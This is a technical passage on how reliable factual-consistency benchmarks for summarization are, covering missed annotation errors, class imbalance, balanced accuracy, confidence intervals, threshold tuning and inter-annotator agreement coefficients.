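The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate roughly how much both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two catches. If the searches are independent, the total is about the first count times the second, divided by the overlap. The sentence-level workers found 35 summaries and the experts found 43, including 24 that both groups found, so the estimated total is 35 × 43 / 24, or about 63. Together the two groups found 54, so by this estimate they missed about nine. The GPT-4-assisted workers found six more.

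This estimate is probably too low. Errors that are hard for one group to see are usually hard for the next group too, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance. Some of the 36 remaining consistent summaries may therefore contain errors that nobody has found.

In StorySumm, 25 of the 61 "consistent" labels (41%) were wrong, but this rate does not carry over to other datasets. It is high because annotators missed the errors in 25 of the 60 summaries that had them, and because so many of the summaries had errors. By the formula above, if only 10% of the summaries had contained an error, the same miss rate would have left hidden errors in about 4% of those labeled consistent.

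Help from a language model did not always lead annotators to find more errors. Subbiah and colleagues also tried other protocols on the 33 trial summaries, 25 of which are inconsistent according to the merged labels. Four Upwork workers who judged whole summaries without help caught 12 of the 25. Another four, who first read Claude's critique of each summary, caught nine. Five workers who read GPT-4's arguments for and against one possible inconsistency caught 16, but they also rejected three of the eight consistent summaries. The protocol with several suggestions caught 21 and wrongly rejected one, but it has an advantage in this comparison because the merged labels are partly based on its findings.

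### Checking AggreFact with GPT-4

Laban and colleagues found missed errors in AggreFact's subset of summaries from the newest systems by examining cases where GPT-4's output differed from the labels. GPT-4 classified 101 summaries as inconsistent that were labelled consistent, and it generated an explanation for each. An annotator compared the explanations with the texts and judged 80 of them correct or partly correct. A partly correct explanation identifies at least one real inconsistency but also includes something wrong or irrelevant, so all 80 summaries should have been labelled inconsistent. They conclude that at least 6% of the subset is mislabelled, although they give a figure above 7% in their introduction.

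The check gives only a lower bound because it could not reveal errors that both GPT-4 and the original annotators missed. There may be many such errors, since GPT-4 rejected only 21 of the 60 inconsistent StorySumm summaries when Subbiah and colleagues asked it for a plain verdict on each summary. The other 21 of the 101 AggreFact summaries may also contain errors, because an explanation can be wrong while the summary has a different error.

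Laban and colleagues also did not check the summaries that GPT-4 accepted but the dataset labelled "inconsistent", some of which the original annotators may have mislabelled. GPT-4 cannot point to a passage that proves a summary has no errors, so a person would have had to check each of these in full. The result therefore shows that many "consistent" labels are wrong, but not whether AggreFact has too many "consistent" labels or too few. Laban and colleagues call the method opportunistic and say that it cannot confirm the remaining labels. They built a new benchmark, SummEdits, instead of repairing the old one.

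Even the lower bound depends on annotators' judgement. An annotator who reads a plausible explanation before looking for the error may accept a weak objection, as some of StorySumm's workers did.

### Missed errors in DeFacto and RAGTruth

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reviews existing labels more thoroughly. It starts from DeFacto, a dataset of summaries with written explanations of their errors, which was created to study how human feedback helps to correct summaries. An incomplete list of errors is still useful for that purpose, since fixing any of them improves the summary, but it is a poor basis for testing metrics.

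Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a language model suggest as many further errors as possible and reviewed the suggestions themselves. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto labelled consistent, 128 contained errors. Across the roughly 1,600 summaries they reviewed, the number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. One person reviewed most of the summaries, but two people independently reviewed a sample of 150 and agreed on 88% of the judgements. The researchers acknowledge that some errors may still be missing.

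RAGTruth, one of the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact, consists of language model responses in which annotators marked unsupported passages. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two re-annotations. RAGTruth++ covers 408 responses and raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues produced RAGTruth-Enhance, which covers 2,675 responses. They used a language model to find 1,546 cases where the original annotation looked wrong, and two of the researchers reviewed them all. The reviewers found at least one error in 676 responses where the original annotators had marked nothing.

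Many of the additions are slight changes to a fact. One source says an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and five crew), but the response says it affected 100 passengers and five crew. Another source calls a plaintiff Joe Doe, and the response calls him John Doe.

Yu and colleagues left the other 1,129 responses unchanged because the language model's labels matched those of the original annotators. They checked 70 of these and found the labels more than 98% accurate, which means at most one mistake. A sample of that size cannot rule out an error rate of 7% or 8%.

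### Summaries with one wrong sentence

Annotators who judge a whole summary may go by their overall impression. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) looked for signs of this in four benchmarks. They had five language models judge each sentence as 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported), then combined the sentence scores by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum follows the strict definition, since one unsupported sentence makes it 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence gets 0.67.

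If annotators apply the strict definition and the models judge sentences accurately enough, the human labels should correlate better with a summary's minimum sentence score than with its mean. On two of the benchmarks, the labels correlated better with the mean for all five models. On the other two, they did so for three of the five, often by very small margins. Zhang and colleagues conclude that annotators tend to accept summaries that are mostly correct.

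The same pattern could arise if annotators apply the strict definition but miss errors at random. An annotator who misses each error 40% of the time will accept 40% of summaries with one error but only 6% of those with three. Under either explanation, summaries wrongly labeled "consistent" will tend to be almost entirely correct.

Zhang and colleagues also reviewed up to 25 summaries from each benchmark that were labeled consistent but contained at least one sentence that all five models rejected. They checked each of those sentences. AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-Other in the table are parts of LLM-AggreFact.

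| Benchmark | Share of "consistent" summaries with a sentence rejected by all five models | Rejected sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The 40% for AggreFact-Other is an unreliable estimate of missed errors. Much of that material does not consist of ordinary summaries, and the software often split it into fragments that make no checkable claim. In a separate random sample, the reviewer could not judge 54% of the "sentences". The 2% for AggreFact-CNN looks low compared with the result of Laban and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues required all five models to agree and left out one-sentence summaries.

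Labelling individual sentences only reduces the problem, because a sentence can make several claims. Zhang and colleagues split the sentences of TofuEval into single claims and had the same five language models check them. In 13.9% of the sentences labelled consistent, all five models rejected at least one claim. The researchers reviewed ten of these sentences and confirmed an error in only four, so agreement among language models does not prove an error.

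### Trivial and debatable errors

A merged label set can also label too many summaries inconsistent. If a summary counts as inconsistent whenever any protocol rejects it, each new protocol can add false alarms, just as each new annotator can under an any-vote rule. The risk is greatest when a language model has to suggest an error for every summary. In one StorySumm case, GPT-4 flagged the claim that a character called Hope was a victim of a curse, on the grounds that the curse was aimed at her father. The workers accepted this as an error, although Hope says in the story that she was cursed.

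Subbiah and colleagues filtered out such cases when they reviewed the GPT-4-assisted results. They did not review the sentence-level workers' objections in the same way, even though the experts had accepted 11 of the 35 summaries that those workers rejected. This does not affect the 25 labels that changed from consistent to inconsistent, because the experts agreed on 19 of them after discussion and the other six passed the review. However, the experts and reviewers all came from the same research team, so no outsider confirmed the changes.

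The filter was meant to remove only incorrect objections, so trivial ones could remain. Confusing a man with his husband is an error by these benchmarks' definition, but many readers would not care.

Other errors are debatable. In a follow-up study of StorySumm, Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, marked a sentence as subjective if it had one of four features:

- wording that only partly matches the story
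- a very minor detail that the story does not state
- a missing step in the account of why something happened
- an explicit statement of something the story only implies

One summary says that aliens abducted the narrator, while the story mentions only strange figures and a beam of light. Most of the sentences labelled inconsistent were also subjective. This supports the objection, but the researchers had derived the four features partly from the annotators' disagreements and explanations, so some overlap was likely anyway. Some of the 25 changed labels may therefore belong to ambiguous summaries rather than clearly inconsistent ones.

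Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed 181 summaries on which they could not decide. Their totals imply that 88 of these were among the 500 that DeFacto had labelled consistent. Only 284 of the 500, or 57%, kept that label.

Annotators can also record how serious each error is. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023), six clinicians marked errors in summaries of hospital stays as minor or critical. An error was critical if it could harm the patient's present or future treatment. With these labels, researchers can test metrics on all errors or only on the critical ones, without asking annotators to ignore minor ones.

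## Unequal class sizes and what they do to scores

Many factuality datasets have one large class and one small one, because the summarizers they cover made errors in either very few summaries or almost all of them. Fifteen mislabelled summaries hardly matter in a class of 800, but they make up about a sixth of a class of 95.

### What a constant answer earns

The table shows the share of consistent summaries that Laban and colleagues report for each of SummaC's six datasets. The last two columns, calculated from those shares, give the accuracy of a program that always answers with the more common label and the F1 of one that always answers "consistent".

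| Dataset | Test summaries | Consistent | Accuracy of the better constant answer | F1 of always "consistent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | 634 | 6.6% | 93.4 | 12.4 |
| XSumFaith | 1,250 | 10.2% | 89.8 | 18.5 |
| FRANK | 1,575 | 33.2% | 66.8 | 49.8 |
| CoGenSumm | 400 | 49.8% | 50.2 | 66.5 |
| FactCC | 503 | 85.0% | 85.0 | 91.9 |
| SummEval | 850 | 90.6% | 90.6 | 95.1 |

Polytope's share of consistent summaries is so low because SummaC's labelling rule counted omissions and additions as inconsistencies. These datasets are still in use; *Rating Roulette* (2025), for example, tested language models as judges on SummaC.

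If "consistent" is the positive class, a program that always answers "consistent" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of summaries labeled consistent. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p), which is 95.1% on SummEval. The same program has an F1 of 0 when "inconsistent" is the positive class.

Plain accuracy has a similar problem. SummaC-Conv was the best metric on SummEval in Laban and colleagues' comparison, with a balanced accuracy of 81.7. A metric that classified 81.7% of each class correctly would also have a plain accuracy of 81.7, nine points below the score for giving the same answer every time. Under balanced accuracy, a constant answer scores 50 on every dataset.

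### What balanced accuracy repairs

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) examines how common scores behave when one class grows and the classifier's error rates within each class stay the same. Accuracy and macro F1 change, but balanced accuracy does not. Balanced accuracy equals the accuracy the classifier would have if both classes were the same size.

The invented metric in the earlier confusion matrix had an accuracy of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.70 on a test set with 80% consistent summaries. If only 20% were consistent, its accuracy would fall to 0.58, but its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.70.

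The choice of score can decide which of two classifiers ranks higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two automatic judges on 1,000 items, 83 of them safety violations. Judge A found 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B found 47 and raised 69. Judge B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), F1 (0.47 to 0.45) and macro F1, but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

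Someone who has to read every alarm might reasonably prefer Judge B. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because they want to compare how often different models misbehave. Their argument also applies to summarizers. If a share x of a summarizer's output is consistent, a metric with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR will label this share consistent:

TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

The gap between two summarizers' measured shares therefore equals the gap between their true shares times (TPR − FPR), which is 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. A metric with a balanced accuracy of 0.75 shrinks a true gap of ten points to five. The derivation assumes that the metric has the same error rates on both summarizers. That is doubtful when one is much newer than the other, since metrics detect the errors of newer summarizers less reliably.

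Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked a set of models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. But they drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so the judges usually differed far more than the leading metrics on a benchmark do. The advantage of balanced accuracy may therefore be smaller in practice.

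Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal classes by giving more weight to each summary in the smaller class. On SummEval, misclassifying one inconsistent summary lowers the score by about 0.63 points, while misclassifying one consistent summary lowers it by about 0.06. On Polytope with SummaC's labels, a consistent summary counts 14 times as much as an inconsistent one. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) describes balanced accuracy as unsuitable for extremely unequal classes because it overweights the minority class.

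### How the smaller class limits precision

A test set is only a sample, and a different sample of summaries would give a somewhat different score. For a share p measured on n independent cases, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies this textbook formula to recall, where n is the size of the class and not of the whole test set. Balanced accuracy averages two such shares, measured on separate summaries, so its standard error is

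½ × √( TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + TNR(1 − TNR)/n₀ )

where TNR is the true negative rate, n₁ the number of consistent summaries and n₀ the number of inconsistent ones.

SummEval's test set has about 770 consistent and 80 inconsistent summaries. If a metric gets 80% of each class right, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is ½ × √(0.16/770 + 0.16/80) = 0.0235. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.6 points, either way. With 425 summaries in each class, it would extend about 2.7 points.

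Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 80 inconsistent summaries. Adding 770 more consistent summaries would narrow the interval from ±4.6 to ±4.5 points, while adding 80 more inconsistent ones would narrow it to ±3.4.

The next table applies the formula to all six datasets, again with both rates at 0.8. The last column gives the size of an evenly divided test set with the same margin of error.

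| Dataset | Smaller class | 95% margin | Equivalent even test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | 42 consistent | ±6.3 | 160 |
| FactCC | 75 inconsistent | ±4.9 | 260 |
| SummEval | 80 inconsistent | ±4.6 | 290 |
| CoGenSumm | 199 consistent | ±3.9 | 400 |
| XSumFaith | 128 consistent | ±3.7 | 460 |
| FRANK | 523 consistent | ±2.1 | 1,400 |

XSumFaith has three times as many test summaries as CoGenSumm, but its scores are only slightly more precise.

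These margins apply to one metric's score. The margin for the difference between two metrics depends on how often they disagree, because summaries that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose two metrics each get 80% of both classes right on SummEval. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of the summaries, and the difference between their scores has a margin of 6.5 points. If they disagree on only 10%, the margin is 3.6 points. Laban and colleagues tested such differences by repeatedly resampling the summaries. SummaC-Conv's 9.2-point lead over QuestEval on SummEval was significant at the 99% level, but their half-point gap on FRANK was not significant.

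The formula becomes unreliable when a class is very small or a rate is close to 1. In Anglin's simulations, intervals based on it were among the least accurate, and some contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The simplest kind of bootstrap, which resamples the data and takes the middle 95% of the results, also did badly.

Anglin recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which behaves roughly as if the sample contained two extra successes and two extra failures. For a recall of 0.88 measured on 30 cases, the textbook interval runs from 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval from 0.719 to 0.955. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that intervals for class-averaged scores need more data to become reliable than intervals for pooled scores do.

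The formula also treats every summary as independent, although most datasets contain several summaries of each article. Polytope's ten summarizers all summarized the same 150 articles. If an article is confusing, a metric may misjudge all its summaries, so the real margins are probably wider than those in the table. Anglin found that, for a similar reason, intervals need a correction when one person has written several of the texts.

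### Wrong labels in a small class

Suppose SummEval's true counts are 770 consistent and 80 inconsistent summaries, and annotators wrongly label 2% of the consistent ones. The "inconsistent" class then contains about 15 consistent summaries along with the 80 inconsistent ones, so about 16% of its labels are wrong. A metric that classified every summary correctly would appear to get only 80 of 95 inconsistent summaries right, for a balanced accuracy of about 92%.

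The same 2% error rate among the 80 inconsistent summaries would barely change the score. About two of them would be mislabeled as consistent and counted with the 770 consistent ones, and the perfect metric would still score 99.9.

Missed errors do the most harm in datasets where most summaries are inconsistent. If XSumFaith truly had 1,122 inconsistent summaries and 128 consistent ones, and annotators missed the errors in 5% of the inconsistent ones, they would label 56 inconsistent summaries "consistent", making 30% of that class wrong. On SummEval, where most summaries are consistent, false alarms do more damage than missed errors.

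### Test slices that contain only one class

In the extreme case, one class is missing from the test set. Balanced accuracy is then undefined, because one of its two rates would be zero divided by zero. Some software, including the widely used scikit-learn library, leaves out the missing class and returns the other rate. The result looks like an ordinary balanced accuracy, but a model that always predicts the remaining class scores 100.

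This appears to have happened in AggreFact. Tang and colleagues divided their test summaries by dataset and by the age of the summarizer, and some of the subsets were tiny. The class counts below are inferred from the published scores rather than counted from the labels.

One slice, containing 34 Polytope summaries by the newest summarizers, almost certainly has only consistent summaries. SummaC-ZS scored 0.971 on it, SummaC-Conv 0.735, QAFactEval 0.324, DAE 0.294 and QuestEval 0.176. These scores equal 33/34, 25/34, 11/34, 10/34 and 6/34, as they would if all the summaries had the same label and each score were the share that the metric got right. The only other split that could produce 0.971 is 17 consistent and 17 inconsistent summaries. That is very unlikely, because QuestEval would then have done far worse than guessing, and because Polytope's annotators found few errors other than omissions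 and additions, except in the output of one early summarizer.

The 50 SummEval summaries by early Transformer models (the first summarizers built on the network design behind today's language models) show the same pattern. All nine metrics' scores are multiples of 1/50, from 0.58 to 0.82, which fits only if the summaries all belong to one class or are split evenly between the two. An even split seems unlikely, because it would make 25 of the 50 summaries inconsistent, while fewer than one in ten is inconsistent in the dataset as a whole.

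A third slice has 25 summaries from Goyal'21. DAE scored 0.188 and QuestEval 0.146, and only a split of 24 to 1 can produce both numbers, as 9/48 and 7/48. The single summary in the smaller class therefore determines half of every score, and a metric that classified it correctly would score at least 0.5. Eight of the nine metrics scored less, so all eight must have misclassified it. The ninth, ChatGPT prompted to give a rating from 0 to 100, scored exactly 0.5, so it either misclassified only that summary or classified only that summary correctly.

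Polytope's 150 summaries by early Transformer models may be split nearly as unevenly. Their scores fit a split of 148 to 2, but with this many summaries, the rounded scores may fit other splits too.

Such small slices can still affect the overall results. Tang and colleagues weighted each slice by its size when they averaged the scores for each age group, so the 34 Polytope summaries carry 6% of the weight in the score for the newest CNN and Daily Mail summaries. The last column below shows the averages without those 34 summaries.

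| Metric | Published average | Without the 34 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| QuestEval | 63.7 | 66.7 |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3 | 61.2 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6 | 63.5 |
| DAE | 59.4 | 61.4 |

SummaC-ZS falls from third place to last, but trails DAE by only 0.2 points. QuestEval and QAFactEval gain two to three points because they no longer lose credit for rejecting consistent summaries in a slice that had no inconsistent ones.

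The effect is larger for the early Transformer models, where the 150 Polytope summaries make up 40% of the test data. SummaC-ZS leads the published averages with 76.5, and SummaC-Conv is second with 69.8. Without the Polytope summaries, QAFactEval leads with 66.7 and SummaC-ZS falls to 62.9.

### Thresholds chosen from a few examples

A small class also makes it hard to choose a threshold. Tang and colleagues chose one for each slice, using a validation slice of similar size. Suppose a validation slice has 33 consistent summaries and one inconsistent one, and a metric scores the inconsistent summary higher than 27 of the others. A threshold below every score accepts all 34 summaries and gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50. A threshold just above the inconsistent summary's score rejects it along with 27 consistent ones, and balanced accuracy rises to (6/33 + 1)/2 = 0.59.

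Tuning would select the higher threshold, and the metric would then reject about four fifths of the consistent summaries in the test slice. A threshold chosen this way could explain why QuestEval rejected 28 of the 34 Polytope summaries.

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, measured the benefit of tuning on 45 classification tasks. Tuning lowered F1 slightly when the larger class was less than five times the size of the smaller one. It raised F1 by 0.12 on average at ratios between 15 and 40, but by only 0.045 at ratios above 100. Musayev suggests that at extreme ratios the validation data contain too few minority cases to choose a good threshold. None of the tasks involved checking summaries, and 30 of the 45 used artificial data, so the exact ratios may not carry over. The explanation should apply more widely, because a small validation set can have too few minority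 cases even at much lower ratios.

The next table extends the earlier comparison of separate and single thresholds on AggreFact to five metrics and adds the XSum summaries. All the summaries come from the newest systems.

| Metric | CNN and Daily Mail, separate | CNN and Daily Mail, single | XSum, separate | XSum, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 70.3 | 61.0 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| QuestEval | 63.7 | 70.2 | 61.6 | 59.5 |
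| SummaC-ZS | 63.3 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6 | 67.8 | 65.9 | 63.9 |
| DAE | 59.4 | 65.4 | 73.1 | 70.2 |

On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, six of the ten pairs of metrics change order, and SummaC-Conv falls from first to last. On XSum, the order stays the same. The two test sets are almost equal in size, but *MiniCheck* reports that 10% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries are inconsistent, compared with 49% of the XSum summaries. Tang and colleagues also give wider margins of error for the five metrics' single-threshold scores on CNN and Daily Mail (3.2 to 4.4 points) than on XSum (1.2 to 2.7 points).

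Class sizes are probably not the only cause. The summaries in the CNN and Daily Mail half come from four datasets with different annotators and labelling rules, and a single threshold may suit some of them better than others. SummaC-Conv still leads the separate-threshold scores when the single-class Polytope slice is left out, so that slice cannot explain why SummaC-Conv lost first place.

Tuning the threshold can change a ranking even when the validation sets are large. *MiniCheck* tested its metrics on LLM-AggreFact both with a fixed threshold and with thresholds tuned for each dataset. With tuning, SummaC-Conv rose from 62.1 to 71.3 and overtook DAE, QAFactEval and SummaC-ZS, while the best MiniCheck model gained only 0.4 points. On the FactCheck-GPT dataset, SummaC-Conv rose from 53.4, close to the score of a constant answer, to 74.3. Its scores had separated supported from unsupported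 claims fairly well, but the fixed threshold of 0.5 divided them in the wrong place.

In SummaC, Laban and colleagues tuned thresholds on validation sets of 634 to 1,281 summaries, which had little effect on the overall ranking. All eight metrics rank in the same order by average balanced accuracy and by average ROC-AUC, which needs no threshold.

### Averaging over datasets

Most users see only the final average. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), for example, describes the MiniCheck model it tests as the highest-ranked on LLM-AggreFact.

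An unweighted average counts a dataset with a tiny class as much as one with hundreds of examples of each class. By the formula above, a metric that gets 80% of each class right has a margin of about 1.8 points on SummaC's average over six datasets. Polytope supplies 12% of the test summaries but a third of the variance in that average, while FRANK supplies 30% of the summaries and 4% of the variance.

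Class sizes are also unequal in LLM-AggreFact, where the share of unsupported claims in the ten original datasets ranges from 10% in AggreFact-CNN to 77% in REVEAL. AggreFact-CNN has only about 56 inconsistent summaries, so scores on it have a margin of error of 5.5 points. The dataset supplies 4% of the test claims but accounts for 28% of the variance in the benchmark's average score. That average has a margin of error of about one point.

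Pooling all the summaries before calculating balanced accuracy would reduce this noise, but it would let a metric score well merely by detecting which dataset a summary came from. Suppose a program labels everything in SummEval "consistent" and everything in XSumFaith "inconsistent". It labels 770 of the 898 consistent summaries and 1,122 of the 1,202 inconsistent ones correctly. Its pooled balanced accuracy is about 90, but the average of its balanced accuracies on the two datasets is 50.

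A real metric could gain in the same way without its designers intending it. XSum summaries are freely worded and often wrong, while CNN and Daily Mail summaries are mostly copied and usually right. A metric that only measured how much of a summary was copied would therefore look good on the pooled data. Averaging by dataset removes most of this advantage but makes the final score depend more on the few labels in the smallest classes.

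## What agreement between annotators does and does not show

Dataset papers usually report a coefficient of agreement between annotators to support their labels, although *CADS* (2024), a review of research on dialogue summarization, found that many studies leave it out. Labels can be bad despite a high coefficient or good despite a low one, partly because the coefficient depends on class sizes.

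### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of summaries that two annotators label the same way. It can be high by chance. If two annotators ignore the articles and each answers "consistent" at random nine times out of ten, they still agree on 82% of the summaries on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance given the annotators' label frequencies. The table shows two invented pairs of annotators. Each pair labels 100 summaries and agrees on 90.

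| | Equal classes | Unequal classes |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "consistent" | 45 | 85 |
| Both choose "inconsistent" | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first chooses "inconsistent" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second chooses "inconsistent" | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. It averages raw agreement over all pairs of annotators and calculates chance agreement from their pooled labels.

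Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) uses it because it handles several annotators, missing answers and ordered ratings, where a 5 and a 4 count as a smaller disagreement than a 5 and a 1. With only two labels, alpha behaves much like kappa, and it gives 0.80 and 0.45 for the two tables.

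Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses a different chance term from kappa's. With two labels, it is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of either label. This term shrinks as the classes become more unequal, whereas kappa's grows. For the unequal table it is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88, twice kappa for the same votes. With equal classes, both coefficients are 0.80.

### Is the drop in kappa a flaw?

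Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox, and Gwet designed AC1 to avoid it. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) used AC1 for this reason when annotators checked whether "key facts" extracted by language models were correct and important. About 94% of the facts passed, and AC1 was 0.88. For the consistency of summary sentences, the paper reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. The key-fact labels are not necessarily more reliable than the consistency labels, because the unequal table also gives an AC1 of 0.88 and its kappa is 0.44.

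The statistician Werner Vach defended kappa in 2005, arguing that its dependence on class sizes does not matter, since a correction for chance has to take the label frequencies into account. The unequal table supports this view. Each annotator labelled ten summaries inconsistent, and the other confirmed only five of them, compared with 45 out of 50 when the classes were equal. Factuality benchmarks test whether metrics can find errors, so it matters that half of the errors each annotator recorded are in dispute. AC1 does not reflect this. If the annotators had agreed on 90 consistent summaries and no inconsistent ones, AC1 would have been 0.89, slightly higher than before, while kappa would have fallen to −0.05.

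However, a low kappa does not prove that the annotators were careless. Suppose all four annotators in the table are wrong on 5.3% of summaries, independently and at the same rate in both classes. Each pair then agrees on 90% of summaries, whatever the class sizes. About 5% of an annotator's "inconsistent" labels are wrong when the classes are equal, but half are wrong in the unequal table. The lower kappa correctly reflects the worse labels in the small class, even though the annotators are equally good.

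Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for each label. In the unequal table, agreement is 94% for "consistent" and 50% for "inconsistent", and these figures are more informative than either coefficient.

For *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024), Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues hired two experts for each of three kinds of text: linguists for news, attorneys for legislative bills and doctors for medical articles. Each pair checked 100 summaries. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, assuming the two experts in each pair rejected about the same number of summaries.

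| Summaries | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Rejected by both | Rejected by only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.80 | 0.56 | 25 | 20 |
| Bills | 0.72 | 0.37 | 19 | 28 |
| Medical articles | 0.85 | 0.15 | 2 | 15 |

The doctors had the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa. Ramprasad and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the small number of errors, and the calculation supports this explanation. But it also means that the doctors confirmed each other's objections in only about two of 17 cases. The four metrics in the study had correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 with the news labels and −0.03 to 0.11 with the medical labels. Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that the medical summaries had too few errors for a reliable test, but labels that a second doctor could not reproduce would also lower the correlations.

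Unequal classes don't explain every low kappa in the study. By the same calculation, the linguists and the attorneys each rejected about 15% of individual sentences, yet kappa was 0.65 for the linguists, who labeled news, and 0.17 for the attorneys, who labeled bills. Since the class sizes were nearly identical, the gap must come from raw agreement, which was 0.91 among the linguists and 0.79 among the attorneys.

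### From kappa to an error rate

Under certain assumptions, kappa can be converted into an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Suppose the classes are equal, and each annotator is wrong on a share e of the summaries in both classes, independently of the other. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in (1 − e)² + e² of cases. Chance agreement is 0.5, so

κ = ((1 − e)² + e² − 0.5) / 0.5 = (1 − 2e)²

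and therefore e = (1 − √κ) / 2. The last column below gives the share of wrong labels after a majority vote of three such annotators.

| Kappa | Errors per annotator | Errors after a majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.60 | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| 0.50 | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.40 | 18.4% | 8.9% |
| 0.20 | 27.6% | 18.7% |

These figures are fairly reassuring, since the majority label would be right about 94% of the time even at a seemingly poor kappa of 0.5. But real datasets rarely meet the assumptions behind them, and violating each one has a different effect.

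For unequal classes, the more general formula is

κ = b(1 − b)(1 − m − f)² / (q(1 − q))

where b, m and f are again the share of summaries with an error, the share of those that an annotator misses, and the share of good summaries that the annotator wrongly rejects. The share that the annotator rejects altogether is q = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f. If only 10% of summaries contain an error, annotators who are wrong 14.6% of the time have a kappa of 0.26 instead of 0.50. A kappa of 0.50 would then require an error rate of about 7%. But even at that lower rate, about 41% of each annotator's "inconsistent" labels would be wrong, and so would 12% of those that a majority of three assigned.

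Annotators may also make more errors on one class than on the other. The annotators in an earlier example missed 40% of inconsistent summaries and wrongly rejected 5% of consistent ones. If half of the summaries are inconsistent, their kappa is 0.34. The simple formula converts this to an error rate of 21%, close to the true average of 22.5%. But for a majority vote, the formula gives an error rate of 11%. The true rate is 18%, because voting removes nearly all the wrong rejections but few of the missed inconsistencies.

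The most harmful failure is a lack of independence between annotators' errors. Suppose one summary in ten is likely to mislead every annotator in the same way, for instance because the article is easy to misread. Each annotator accepts the misleading reading in 94.7% of these cases and labels 94.7% of the other summaries correctly. If the classes are equal in size, kappa is still 0.80, but each annotator is wrong on 14% of summaries. A majority vote is wrong on 11%, compared with 0.8% if the errors were independent, and adding annotators would not correct the shared errors. StorySumm's sentence-level labels had a kappa of 0.85 even though annotators missed many errors.

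Annotators who receive the same help can agree on a wrong label, just as they can when they share a misreading. Lee and colleagues showed their crowd workers a language model's verdict on each sentence, along with its reasoning. On meeting transcripts, the workers reached an alpha of 0.65, compared with the 0.40 that Lee and colleagues calculated for TofuEval's linguists. The researchers planted tasks with known answers to catch workers who simply copied the model, but a plausible wrong verdict could still lead three careful workers to the same mistake, which would raise alpha.

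### How many annotators are enough?

Papers on factuality often cite the same experiment on annotator agreement but report its result differently. Laban and colleagues cite it as evidence that high agreement can take as many as eight annotators. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, write that kappa reached 0.75 only with twelve annotations per example. They had tried crowdsourcing for the FactCC dataset, found the agreement too low, and labelled the data themselves.

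The original experiment, in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), supports neither number. Two people from the researchers' lab labelled the 140 sentences of 50 summaries and merged their labels into a reference. The researchers then collected 14 crowd labels for each sentence. They merged subsets of different sizes with MACE, a statistical model that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable, and compared the results with the reference. Kappa was already substantial with three workers and levelled off at 0.74 with nine.

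This kappa measures how well merged crowd labels match expert labels, not how well the workers agree with each other. Adding workers can make the merged labels more reliable, but it does not raise agreement among the workers, because the average agreement between pairs of workers stays the same.

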